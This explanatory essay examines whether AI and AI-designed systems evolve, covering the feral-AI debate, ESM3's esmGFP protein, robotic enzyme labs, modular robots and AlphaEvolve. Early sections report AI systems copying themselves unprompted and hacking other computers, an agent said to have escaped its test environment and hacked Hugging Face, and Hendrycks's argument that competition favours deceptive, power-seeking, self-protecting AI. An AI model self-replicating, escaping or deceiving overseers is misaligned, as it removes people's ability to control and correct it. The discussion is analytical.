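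Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and people would have obedient AI to hunt the feral kind. Early humans did drive several large animals to extinction, but he considers this an exception because those animals had no comparable intelligence on their side. If he is right, fast evolution would not give feral AI a decisive advantage, because the defenders could improve as well. His prediction depends on the obedient AI staying obedient and keeping up.

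Müller and colleagues answered in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can fail because testers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, and may miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports them. If an AI fails disastrously once in a million uses, the chance of seeing it fail at least once in 10,000 tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

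They also cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think such abilities could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also rejects the appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before a danger is certain. He thinks the principle has done harm when applied to nuclear power and vaccines. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, so the two sides agree on the most important practical measure.

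In the comments, a reader objected that Boudry's argument was already out of date. The reader said that an AI agent system running on OpenAI's models had broken out of its test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and moved its control system between public internet services over a weekend with no human help. This shows that AI can already escape supervision for a time. But it was a single escape, with no reported generations in which some variants spread more than others.

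The evidence so far therefore supports Boudry's description of the present better than his confidence about the future. AI systems can copy themselves and vary, but nobody has yet reported a population that did both for many generations without people choosing which variants survived. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI still depends on people for maintenance. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Without one, the two sides could disagree about whether the same system was still domesticated.

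### Selection by competing companies

Hendrycks thinks natural selection could make AI dangerous even if no AI escapes, because companies and armed forces compete and each will adopt whichever AI works best. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows the rule "never break the law", so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Managers may also stop checking an AI's decisions after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. Hendrycks expects such pressures to favour AI that deceives people, seeks power and protects itself, even if some developers build AI that does none of these things.

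Boudry regards this as breeding, because people still choose which AI to use. But people who choose an AI for its profits may also select for traits they haven't noticed. Whether that happens depends on how often dishonest systems do better and on how reliably courts, customers and regulators punish them. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect selfish AI to succeed but does not measure how strong the selection is.

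Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would leave about two and a half seconds for each. A program can copy itself in that time, but a company cannot find out whether the copy is more profitable. If each version were tested on the market for a month, 80 years would allow only 960 generations. Billions of generations would require a faster form of selection, such as an automatic test or direct competition between programs for computers.

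### Selection among machines

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, argues that selection would act on hardware as well as software. An AI that ran its own mines, factories and data centres would consist of a vast number of physical parts. Designs that lasted longer, or that caused the factories to make more of them, would become more common, whatever else they did to the world. Putting a single AI in charge would not prevent this, because that AI would also have many parts that differed from one another. Ellen expects the machines' surroundings to change gradually to suit them, until people could no longer live there.

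The argument is right that a program may look harmless while the factories that support it compete with people for land, energy and water, which a debate about software can miss. It is less clear that natural selection would control how those factories developed. A worn chip does not pass its defects on to the next chip, because the factory copies a design. Manufacturers also try to make every copy alike, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. At present, engineers and customers choose between designs, so hardware is at least as domesticated as software. An AI that replaced the engineers could also inspect new designs and reject harmful ones. Ellen replies that an AI could control the evolution of its own parts only within limits, but nobody has tested where those limits lie.

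Hardware evolution would also require the machines to reproduce. According to *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, computers could succeed humans by evolving only if they could fully replicate without human help. No existing machines come close to this, because people still run the supply chain that makes chips.

Even after machines met that condition, they would evolve much more slowly than programs. A factory takes much longer to build than the new hardware parts it makes, which Ellen suggests might take only days. If a generation of machines took a year, the doubling time that Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, they would go through about 80 generations in a human lifetime, as many as Lenski's bacteria go through in 12 days.

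## A protein said to stand for 500 million years of evolution

Lenski's bacteria had to live through every generation, but an AI can avoid much of that wait by learning from what evolution has already produced. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale announced that its AI model ESM3 had designed a glowing protein very different from any known one. The company estimated that nature would have needed more than 500 million years to produce such a difference. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, and *Science* published the final version in January 2025.

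Laboratory tests confirmed that the protein glows. The claim that it stands for 500 million years of evolution is much weaker, because that figure is a difference between two proteins converted into years, and ESM3 did not simulate any generations.

### How ESM3 fills in a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Their order, called the protein's sequence, largely determines the structure the chain folds into, and the structure determines the protein's function. ESM3 represents sequence, structure and function with symbols called tokens. One token gives the kind of amino acid at each position, another gives its arrangement among its nearest neighbours, and others stand for keywords that describe the protein's function.

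Hayes and colleagues trained the largest version on 2.78 billion natural proteins. Scientists have measured the structures of relatively few proteins, so most of the 236 million structures in the training data were computer predictions. The team also used another program to generate new sequences to fit the structures, which raised the number of sequences to 3.15 billion.

During training, a program hides some of the tokens, and ESM3 predicts them from the rest. If it hides m tokens, the model's error is:

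L = −(1/m) Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A blind guess among 20 amino acids gives the correct one a probability of 1/20, for an error of ln 20, or about 3.0. A model that gives it a probability of 1/2 has an error of 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this error.

During training, the program sometimes hides a few tokens and sometimes nearly all of them. ESM3 can therefore start from an almost empty protein and fill it in step by step, and a researcher can specify any part of the sequence, structure or function in advance.

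Training the largest version of ESM3 took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 10<sup>17</sup> times less than Cotra's estimate for simulating the evolution of intelligence. Designing proteins is a far narrower task, and ESM3 also had a head start because it learned from proteins that natural selection had already tested.

### Two rounds in the laboratory

Green fluorescent protein (GFP) makes some jellyfish glow. Its chain folds into a barrel, and three amino acids in the middle react with one another to form the part that emits light. Biologists attach GFP to other proteins to see where they go in a cell. A few random mutations usually stop it from glowing. Engineers have improved GFP by changing 5 to 15 of its 238 amino acids, and in rare cases they have changed 40 to 50 without destroying the glow.

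Hayes and colleagues wanted a GFP much further from the known ones. According to the supplement to the final version of their paper (2025), they used a medium-sized version of ESM3 and prompted it for a protein of 229 amino acids. They specified seven of the amino acids, including those that form the light-emitting part, and the structure around 16 positions. ESM3 generated a structure, then a sequence to fit it, and then revised both in turn.

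| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Structures generated | 38,000 |
| Structures kept | 24,000 |
| Sequences written for them | 92,000 |
| Sequences selected for revision | 320 |
| Designs after revision | 67,000 |
| Designs tested in the first round | 88 |
| New designs based on one result | 6,300 |
| Designs tested in the second round | 90 |

The researchers narrowed down the designs with several automatic scores. One compared each design with a profile of 71 natural GFPs, so known proteins helped guide the selection as well as the training.

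The team ordered DNA for each design, put it into *E. coli*, grew the bacteria for 24 hours, broke them open and measured their glow. According to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* (2025), about 17 of the first 88 designs glowed measurably. The brightest were relatively similar to natural GFPs. B8, a more unusual design, shared only 57% of its sequence with the nearest known protein. It was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to develop its glow instead of less than a day.

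The second round started from B8 and produced several proteins about as bright as natural ones. The team named the best one esmGFP. Its glow still developed more slowly than that of the natural GFPs in the test, but was about as bright after two days. When the researchers replaced two of the amino acids that form the light-emitting part, the glow disappeared, which confirmed that esmGFP produces light in the usual way.

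esmGFP came from a batch of designs that kept more than 90% of B8's sequence, so the two differ at no more than 22 positions. Most of its distance from known proteins therefore arose in the first round, before ESM3 had any laboratory result to work from.

The nearest known protein to esmGFP is tagRFP, which has the same amino acid at 58% of positions and differs at the other 96. TagRFP is an engineered protein, although EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* calls it the closest protein found in nature. The closest natural protein comes from a sea anemone and is 53% identical to esmGFP, differing at 107 positions.

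### From differences to years

To convert this distance into time, Hayes and colleagues took the main green protein from each of six coral species. Biologists have estimated when the ancestors of these species separated. For each pair, the team doubled the time since the last common ancestor, because both lineages had been changing since then. They then drew the best straight line through the results, starting from identical proteins at zero years:

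years = k × (1 − identity)

If 58% identity corresponds to 500 million years, k is about 12 million years per percentage point of difference. Two corals that separated 100 million years ago would count as 200 million years apart, because the time is counted along both lineages, and their green proteins should be about 83% identical. Two natural proteins as different as esmGFP and tagRFP would therefore have had a common ancestor about 250 million years ago.

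Six proteins from one group of animals are a small sample. Each species also has several related proteins, including red and cyan ones, and *Diversity and evolution of coral fluorescent proteins* (2008) found that similar colours often evolved separately. The main green proteins of two corals may therefore descend from different gene copies that separated long before the species did. In that case, the proteins had more time to change than the method assumes, and the estimate of 500 million years would be too low.

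A more basic problem is that the line measures how fast proteins drift apart while they keep the same function. Coral proteins already glowed green, and over hundreds of millions of years they accumulated mutations that did little harm. The estimate shows how long natural proteins usually take to become this different. Evolution may need much less time to solve a problem that affects survival.

The time also depends on the mutation rate. *Recent advances in targeted mutagenesis to expedite the evolution of biological systems* describes OrthoRep, a system in yeast that mutates a chosen gene about 100,000 times as fast as the rest of the genome. If nothing else limited the pace, that alone would shorten 500 million years to:

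500,000,000 / 100,000 = 5,000 years

Yeast also divides every few hours, while corals take years to mature, so the actual time could be far shorter. Biologists have used OrthoRep, which involves the populations, generations and selection that ESM3 lacked, to produce in the laboratory some of the variety that natural enzymes acquired over very long periods. In *Scalable continuous evolution for the generation of diverse enzyme variants* (2020), many separate yeast populations evolved a bacterial enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. The researchers selected only for that ability, but the resulting enzymes could also carry out a range of other reactions.

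### Whether ESM3 simulated evolution

Hayes and colleagues defend the word "simulating" by arguing that ESM3 had to learn which changes evolution can make to proteins. Evolution moves from one protein to another by single mutations, and most of the proteins along the way have to work, or the organism suffers. Today's proteins therefore reveal which changes are possible, and a model has to learn those changes to predict missing amino acids well. Hayes and colleagues call ESM3 an "emergent simulator" for this reason.

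Their best evidence is how few tests they needed. The number of proteins that differ from a given one at exactly 96 of 229 positions is:

(229 choose 96) × 19<sup>96</sup> ≈ 10<sup>189</sup>

Almost none of these would glow, yet the team found B8 by testing 88 designs and then found several bright proteins close to it. ESM3 must have learned a lot about which sequences make a working GFP.

That knowledge does not make ESM3 a simulation of how proteins evolve. The model fills in positions in any order and has no population of organisms that reproduce and die. To get from tagRFP to esmGFP, natural evolution would probably have needed a series of working proteins, each one mutation away from the last, and nobody has shown that such a series exists. EvolutionaryScale acknowledges that the model does not explicitly work within evolutionary constraints, and that analysing the ancestry of a protein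 with no ancestors is "paradoxical".

*Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* (2025) compared several models with standard methods of reconstructing evolution and found that the older ESM2 agreed with those methods more than ESM3 did. One might expect ESM3 to represent family relationships especially well if it designed proteins by learning how they evolve. The result does not refute that argument, since a model might learn which changes are possible without learning which ones happened, but it does suggest that designing proteins and reconstructing their history are separate skills.

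The evolutionary biologist Tiffany Taylor, quoted by IFLScience, worried that people might be too confident about outsmarting nature. The esmGFP result calls for caution because ESM3 did not have to produce fluorescence from scratch. The researchers supplied the essential amino acids, and the training data included natural fluorescent proteins. esmGFP is also no brighter than the natural ones. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) notes that ESM3 often favours known families of proteins, so its success with GFP is weak evidence that it could save as much time on a function that has never evolved.

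The figure of 500 million years is therefore a reasonable, if rough, description of how different esmGFP is, but a poor measure of how much faster AI is than evolution.

### Robots that evolve enzymes

An automated laboratory can run a process much closer to evolution, with real molecules and repeated selection. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes using one at the University of Illinois to improve two enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The first transfers small chemical groups between molecules. The second, a phytase, releases phosphate from plants in animal feed but works poorly at neutral pH.

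ESM2 and a second model chose 180 variants of each enzyme for the first round. Robots changed the DNA, put it into bacteria, grew the bacteria and measured how well each enzyme worked. Another model, trained on the results, proposed the next 90 variants, each with one more mutation. Each round took up to seven days. The table compares the activity of the best variant in each round with that of the natural enzyme.

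| Round | First enzyme | Phytase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 7.5 times |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 9 times |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 11.1 times |

These measurements used the unpurified contents of broken cells. After purification, the best variants of the two enzymes were about 16 and 26 times as active as the natural versions. The process took four weeks and used fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme.

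The model's predictions matched the measurements only weakly, so the laboratory tests were essential. But the tests could also mislead. The improved phytases were highly active only in the presence of a chemical that the researchers had added to protect their samples, and an animal's gut would not contain it. Singh and colleagues quote an old saying in the field, "You get what you screen for". Roboticists face a similar problem, called the reality gap, when a design that succeeds in simulation does worse in the physical world.

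More recent systems have improved other enzymes. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* (2026) reviews one in which AI agents wrote the instructions for the laboratory's machines. In three rounds, the system found an enzyme for reading DNA that made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one. The share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 70%, although improvements usually become harder to find as such a search goes on. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* (2026) describes such successes as narrow and calls engineering whole cells the next step.

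### What a physical round costs

*Of Revolutions and Roadblocks* (2025) notes that the cost of making and reading DNA still limits how many variants researchers can test. Singh and colleagues saved money by reusing pieces of DNA from round to round and by not checking every variant's sequence. In the sample they checked, about 95% were correct.

A larger project gives a better idea of the cost. Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a well-known GFP more cheaply outside living cells, in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and other chemicals. The project followed the same cycle of design, testing and selection as protein evolution, but GPT-5 changed the recipe for the mixture rather than the protein.

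Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, usually four times each. The previous best recipe cost $1,676 a litre. At that price, the ingredients for one test of 20 microlitres cost about three cents, and those for the largest round, with 7,809 recipes, cost about:

7,809 × 4 × $0.0335 ≈ $1,000

This leaves out plates, machines and staff. Smith and colleagues report that most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories comes from chemicals and disposable equipment rather than staff.

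The best recipe reduced the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 a gram and increased the yield by 27%. GPT-5 does not deserve all the credit. The cost per litre fell by about $390, and about $330 of that came from using less cell material and DNA. The laboratory's procedure fixed those amounts, though GPT-5 still had to find recipes that gave a high yield with them. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell material partway through, and at about the same time GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper that described the previous best recipe. Results improved sharply after these changes, but the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

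The choice of test mattered here too. The robots used plates of tiny wells, while the final comparison used larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six best recipes, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. The team used another of the six to make 12 different proteins and could detect only nine.

### When testing takes longer than design

If designing a round takes time d and testing it takes time t, then r rounds take:

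T = r × (d + t)

If design takes ten minutes and testing takes seven days, as in Illinois, designing instantly would shorten the round by only 0.1%. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* (2026) reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse a round and design the next. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so doing both instantly would have saved about 0.2% of the time.

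Better laboratories could save much more. Each mixture usually needed 20 hours to produce its protein. If this reaction and an hour of design were the only delays, the laboratory could complete more than 400 rounds a year instead of about 18. The rest of the time went on work such as preparing and loading chemicals, waiting for busy machines and repeating the best tests by hand. More robots could remove many of these delays but could not speed up the reaction itself. Some tests take even longer, such as checking whether a crop survives the winter, which allows only one round a year however quickly a computer can design the crop.

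More robots would also let a laboratory test more designs in each round. This would make success more likely, but it would not shorten a search in which each step depends on the last. Singh and colleagues added one mutation per round. At one round per week, reaching a protein 96 mutations away would take 96 weeks, even with a thousand times as many robots.

ESM3 covered most of that distance in one round. AI saves time in biology mainly by reducing the number of rounds needed, and it saves the most where evolution has left many examples to learn from. For a new function, the model has fewer examples and needs more laboratory results.

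In principle, a computer could replace the physical test if it predicted the result accurately enough. Researchers already score many programs and chip designs entirely by computer. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that she does not expect biology to reach that point, though she called the question controversial.

People can use these tools too. Academic researchers can download a small version of ESM3, and anyone may use the sequence of esmGFP. An AI that worked without people would need its own laboratory and a supply of chemicals. At Ginkgo, people still prepared the chemicals and loaded them into the machines.

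## Modular robots designed in simulation and rebuilt from spare parts

A robot can be designed quickly on a computer, but somebody still has to build it. If a robot is made of identical modules, a spare can replace any module that fails. Researchers at Northwestern University used a computer to search simulated designs of robots built from identical legs. Another robot built from the same legs kept moving after it lost some of them. At Columbia University, robots made of identical bars picked up spare bars and dropped old ones. People made all the modules, bolted the Northwestern robots together and steered the Columbia robots from a keyboard.

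### How a computer chose the bodies

The Northwestern robots come from Sam Kriegman's research group. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, describe a module with two rods joined by a sphere, 62 centimetres long when straight. The sphere contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board. A single module can roll, turn and jump by itself. It has 18 places where another module can attach, each in three orientations. The number of different robots that two modules can form is:

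(18 × 18 × 3 − 12 × 12 + 18 × 3 − 12) / 2 = 435

The subtractions remove arrangements in which the rods would get in each other's way. Dividing by two avoids counting a robot twice when its identical modules swap places, and the added 18 × 3 corrects for arrangements that swapping leaves unchanged. Five modules can form about 10<sup>11</sup> robots.

Nobody could test every possible design, because each body has to learn to walk before a program can score it. The researchers trained a neural network on 500,000 random designs to describe any body with eight numbers. A search program picked a promising set of eight numbers, tried the resulting body in 4,096 random poses, kept the best pose and trained the robot to walk by reinforcement learning. It then used the robot's score to help predict which untested design to try next.

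Each design trained for 400,000 steps, at 20 steps per simulated second:

400,000 / 20 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours of practice

Yu and colleagues do not report how many designs the search tested or how long it ran. A thousand designs would have needed about 230 days of simulated practice in total, but a computer can train several at once and need not run the simulation in real time.

Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) describes the search as an evolutionary algorithm that bred and mutated designs. The paper's method is Bayesian optimization, a statistical search that tests variants and favours good ones but does not breed them, so it is not simulated evolution in the strict sense.

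Live Science said the modular robots resulted from compressing billions of years of evolution into seconds. Northwestern's article uses that comparison for an earlier robot that could only walk across a table, built by the same laboratory. According to Kriegman's Xenobot Lab, the algorithm behind such designs traces failures in a robot's movement back to specific parts of its body. Like backpropagation, it calculates which changes would help, so it can skip most of the trial and error that evolution needs.

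The modular robots still needed training for every new body. To avoid this, the laboratory is developing a single controller trained on tens of millions of simulated bodies. A designer could then change a robot's shape and see at once whether the change helped.

All 12 searches in a comparison found a design that scored higher in simulation than a four-legged robot designed by people. But people also influenced the search by favouring symmetrical bodies with paired legs in some trials, and one of the three designs they chose to build came from those trials.

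### Walking with missing legs

The researchers 3D-printed the modules' rods and spheres, added the electronics and joined the modules with nuts and bolts. The three robots, with three, four and five modules, crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots and bricks. They also righted themselves after somebody flipped them over with a plank. A separate computer sent commands to their motors over Wi-Fi 20 times a second, although each module's own processor was powerful enough to produce the commands.

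For the damage tests, the team used the human-designed four-legged robot, which has one module for its spine and four for its legs. They first trained separate controllers in simulation for the intact robot and for versions missing one leg, both hind legs or all but one module. They then trained one neural network to imitate all these controllers, using 360 million recorded time steps, or about 208 days of simulated movement. The network had to use the last three seconds of commands and sensor readings to infer which legs were missing.

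The team then removed one hind leg from the physical robot, then the other, and finally everything except one module. In each case, the new controller moved the robot farther than the original controller. With all the legs in place, the two controllers performed about equally well. In simulation, the new controller also usually did better with types of damage that were not in its training, such as a dead motor that was still attached.

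The robot could adapt quickly because it had practised for these injuries, but it did not repair itself. A detached module can roll, but somebody would have to bolt it back on, although Northwestern's article says that a lost leg can "roll home" and rejoin the robot. The Xenobot Lab acknowledges that the robots do not yet do useful work, and suggests that they might do so in minefields and collapsed buildings.

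### Bars that join into larger robots

The modules in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) connect with magnets instead of bolts, so they can join without human hands. Each module is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a motor for each end and a magnet at each tip. The magnets turn freely, so bars can connect at many angles.

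By "robot metabolism", Wyder and colleagues mean that a robot grows or repairs itself with no outside supplies except energy and modules, and no help except from robots made of the same modules. They began with six separate bars and ended with a seven-bar robot. At each stage, the robot gained an ability:

| Shape | Bars | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1 | Crawls forwards and backwards |
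| Triangle | 3 | Steers around obstacles |
| Diamond with a tail | 6 | Crosses a ledge 2.5 centimetres high |
| Tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base) | 6 | Topples itself onto and over obstacles |
| Tetrahedron with a walking stick | 7 | Moves about 66% faster down a slope |

All of this happened physically, but an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, triggering single movements or ready-made sequences. The researchers also built a track to suit the robot. The hardest change was from the flat diamond to the tetrahedron, for which the robot had to crawl off a ledge and lean against an obstacle while it folded. Over 37 attempts, the team kept adjusting the track and the operator learned to control the robot. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

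To find out whether the bars could grow without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which six bars moved at random for 20 minutes. A diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. They argue that one would have appeared with enough time, so the bars could grow even by moving at random. That may be true, but the wait could be very long. If a tetrahedron formed in 0.15% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 would be:

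(1 − 0.0015)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 5%

The actual rate is therefore probably lower than 0.15%, which means an average wait of more than 667 runs, or about nine days of continuous movement. The bars' small batteries probably wouldn't last that long.

One robot can help another form. In another experiment, a tetrahedral robot stood on a raised platform, lowered its walking stick through a slot and lifted a flat group of bars until they could connect into a second tetrahedron. The team worked out the arrangement over 61 trials. Three of the ten attempts after the last change succeeded, and some of the others failed because of operator error, low batteries or a poor Wi-Fi connection.

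### Dropping an old bar and picking up a new one

The seven-bar robot also replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a spare bar lying on the slope and let the old one fall and roll away. Then it toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the new bar and swung it inside its body. It was walking again a little over six minutes after the start.

The researchers call the old bar "dead", but it still had to work well enough to detach itself. A bar lets go by contracting fully, which pulls its magnets inside, so one with a jammed motor could not have detached this way. The software makes a bar contract when its battery runs low, but in the experiment the bar received a command to do so. The old bar was the robot's walking stick, which was the easiest bar to lose because the other six still formed a complete tetrahedron.

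Wyder and colleagues tested another kind of damage by letting robots crawl off a 30-centimetre drop. The magnets came apart on landing, which helped protect the bars from breaking. A triangle, a three-pointed star and a diamond with a tail each recovered their shape at least once, though the diamond needed more than four minutes of manoeuvring. Several other attempts failed, some because bars rolled out of reach.

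### Why simulated robots do better than real ones

Wyder and colleagues measured the reality gap, the loss of performance outside the simulator, by having four of their shapes crawl down a 10-degree slope, in a simulator and on a real carpet. These are their results in millimetres per second:

| Shape | Simulated speed | Real speed | Real speed as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 2.8 | 1.6 | 58% |
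| Triangle | 2.3 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron | 2.2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Tetrahedron with a walking stick | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |

The gap would be wider in ordinary use, because the real speeds were calculated without video of robots that got stuck or strayed off the track.

Much of the difference came from contact and friction. The simulated slope was hard and smooth, while the edges of the real bars sank into the carpet. This helped the tetrahedron, which shifts its weight as it crawls, but the triangle often slid backwards. The real bars also had rough edges and slightly twisted motor shafts. The simulated bars never wore out, but some of the real shafts and connectors came loose with repeated use.

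These errors can lead a program that selects designs by simulated speed to choose one that is slower in reality. In the simulator, the triangle was slightly faster than the tetrahedron, but on the carpet the tetrahedron was more than four times as fast.

A search through many designs makes this problem worse. A design can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour, and the search cannot tell the difference. Suppose that each score is the design's real quality plus an error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning design's score would then be:

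| Designs tested | Winner's score above average | Real quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A longer search still finds a better robot, but the robot's real performance also falls further short of its simulated score. If large simulation errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve, nearly all of the winning robot's score may come from error.

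The Columbia simulator has an error of this kind. It calculates the force between each pair of magnets and adds the results, which exaggerates the pull when more than two meet. The simulated attraction at a joint grows in proportion to the number of bars, but real joints gain strength more slowly than weight, and those with more than four bars are more likely to fail. A program that used this simulator to search for strong structures would tend to favour crowded joints, where the simulator is least accurate. Wyder and colleagues avoided this problem because people chose the shapes.

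### Random variation and real measurements

One remedy is to vary the simulation at random during training, so that a robot cannot succeed by exploiting one particular error. If r(π, θ) is the reward that a controller π earns in a world with properties θ, training looks for the controller with the highest average reward:

J(π) = E<sub>θ</sub>[r(π, θ)]

For example, suppose one way of walking reaches 1 metre per second at one level of friction but fails at four others, while a second reaches 0.6 metres per second at all five. The averages are 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the second walk, which has a lower top speed but is more reliable.

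Yu and colleagues varied the simulated robots' weight by up to 20% either way, the length of their rods from 22 to 28 centimetres and the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8. They added random errors to the sensor readings and motor commands. To imitate Wi-Fi delays, they made the simulated robot carry out either the latest command or the one before it, with equal probability. They started with a narrow range of variation and widened it, because a robot that faces too much variation at first may learn just to stand still.

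Random variation covers only the differences a programmer thinks of. A simulator that varies friction, for instance, may still not model how a robot's edges can sink into carpet. Engineers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator. Yu and colleagues did this for the motors, limiting their simulated force to what the real motors could produce at each speed.

Any correction to the simulated speeds has to address the cause of the error. On average, Columbia's real robots reached 52% of their simulated speeds. Multiplying every simulated speed by 0.52 would make the average more accurate but still wrongly rank the triangle ahead of the tetrahedron. A better correction would adjust the simulated surface and the friction of the bars until all four simulated speeds matched the real ones. The team would need new measurements if the surface changed or the bars wore down.

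On flat ground, the measured speeds of the three robots that Northwestern's search designed followed the predicted order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because that order would occur by chance one time in six. Outdoors, a single module sometimes failed to start rolling on soft or uneven ground. It then moved its joint to random angles until it got going, a simple way to deal with terrain that the simulation left out.

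### Spare parts compared with healing

These robots have a closure of zero, because they make none of their own parts. Each Columbia bar contains two motors, two batteries, a small computer, magnets and plastic parts, and its materials cost more than $200. The robots cannot recharge themselves either, because the bars have no charging circuit.

Exchanging modules can still make a limited supply last much longer. Suppose that 70 bars each work for a year on average, fail at random and do not decay in storage. They are enough for ten seven-bar robots, used one after another. If each robot stopped for good when its first bar failed, it would last a seventh of a year on average, and all ten would last:

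10 × 1/7 ≈ 1.4 years

If a single robot could replace any failed bar with one of the 63 spares, it would keep going until the 64th failure:

64 × 1/7 ≈ 9.1 years

By then only six working bars would be left, too few for the robot, and somebody would have to make more.

An AI might take over the operator's job before it could take over the factories, since the operator already sends commands through a computer. Wyder and colleagues hope to train controllers to do this job, but their simulator is too slow for this. They also plan to add sensors, because the current bars cannot detect where they are or which of their neighbours has failed.

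When skin is cut, cells around the wound divide, and the new cells build their own components from nutrients in the blood, so healing needs no operator or supply of finished parts. A robot that takes in a complete bar is more like a transplant patient, although it has no immune system to reject the part. Taking in a bar can also be much faster than healing. The robot took minutes to gain the bar it used as a walking stick, while a cut takes days to close.

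Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to amino acids. The comparison is partly fair, because people also depend on building blocks from outside. Their bodies cannot make nine of the 20 standard amino acids, so these must come from food. But plants and microbes make those nine from simple chemicals and reproduce by themselves, while every new module needs a motor, a battery and a chip from a factory.

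## Programs and chip designs improved by evolutionary search

Simulated evolution suits software better than robots or proteins because a computer can copy a new program in seconds and test it by running it, while a new robot module has to come from a factory. AI laboratories use simulated evolution to improve the programs that train and run their models. A language model usually generates the changes to a program, in place of random mutation. An automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

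### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system of that name. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working program with the changeable parts marked, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. The first version can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
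2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model writes a change, usually as passages to find and the text that should replace them.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database.

As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the language model supplies the variation and the evaluator is the fitness function.

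A database that kept only the highest scorers could fill up with near-copies of one idea. AlphaEvolve avoids this by borrowing from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. The other divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately.

The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally made better ones. Its evaluators could run easy tests first to discard bad candidates with little computing, and could use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate.

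### Gains in mathematics and at Google

Novikov and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Task | Result | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Exact arithmetic |
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power | Simulation, then measurements in use |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average | Timing on real TPUs |
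| A program for attention, a central calculation in language models | 32% faster | Random inputs, then human experts |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification and TPU designers |

A matrix is a table of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computing power on multiplying matrices. The usual method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48, and it also works on larger matrices if one treats them as 4 × 4 tables of smaller matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which is 4<sup>6</sup>, the saving is:

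1 − (48/49)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 12%

This counts only multiplications. Such methods also need extra additions and memory, so they do not make training 12% faster.

AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The improved search program resulted from 15 successive changes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

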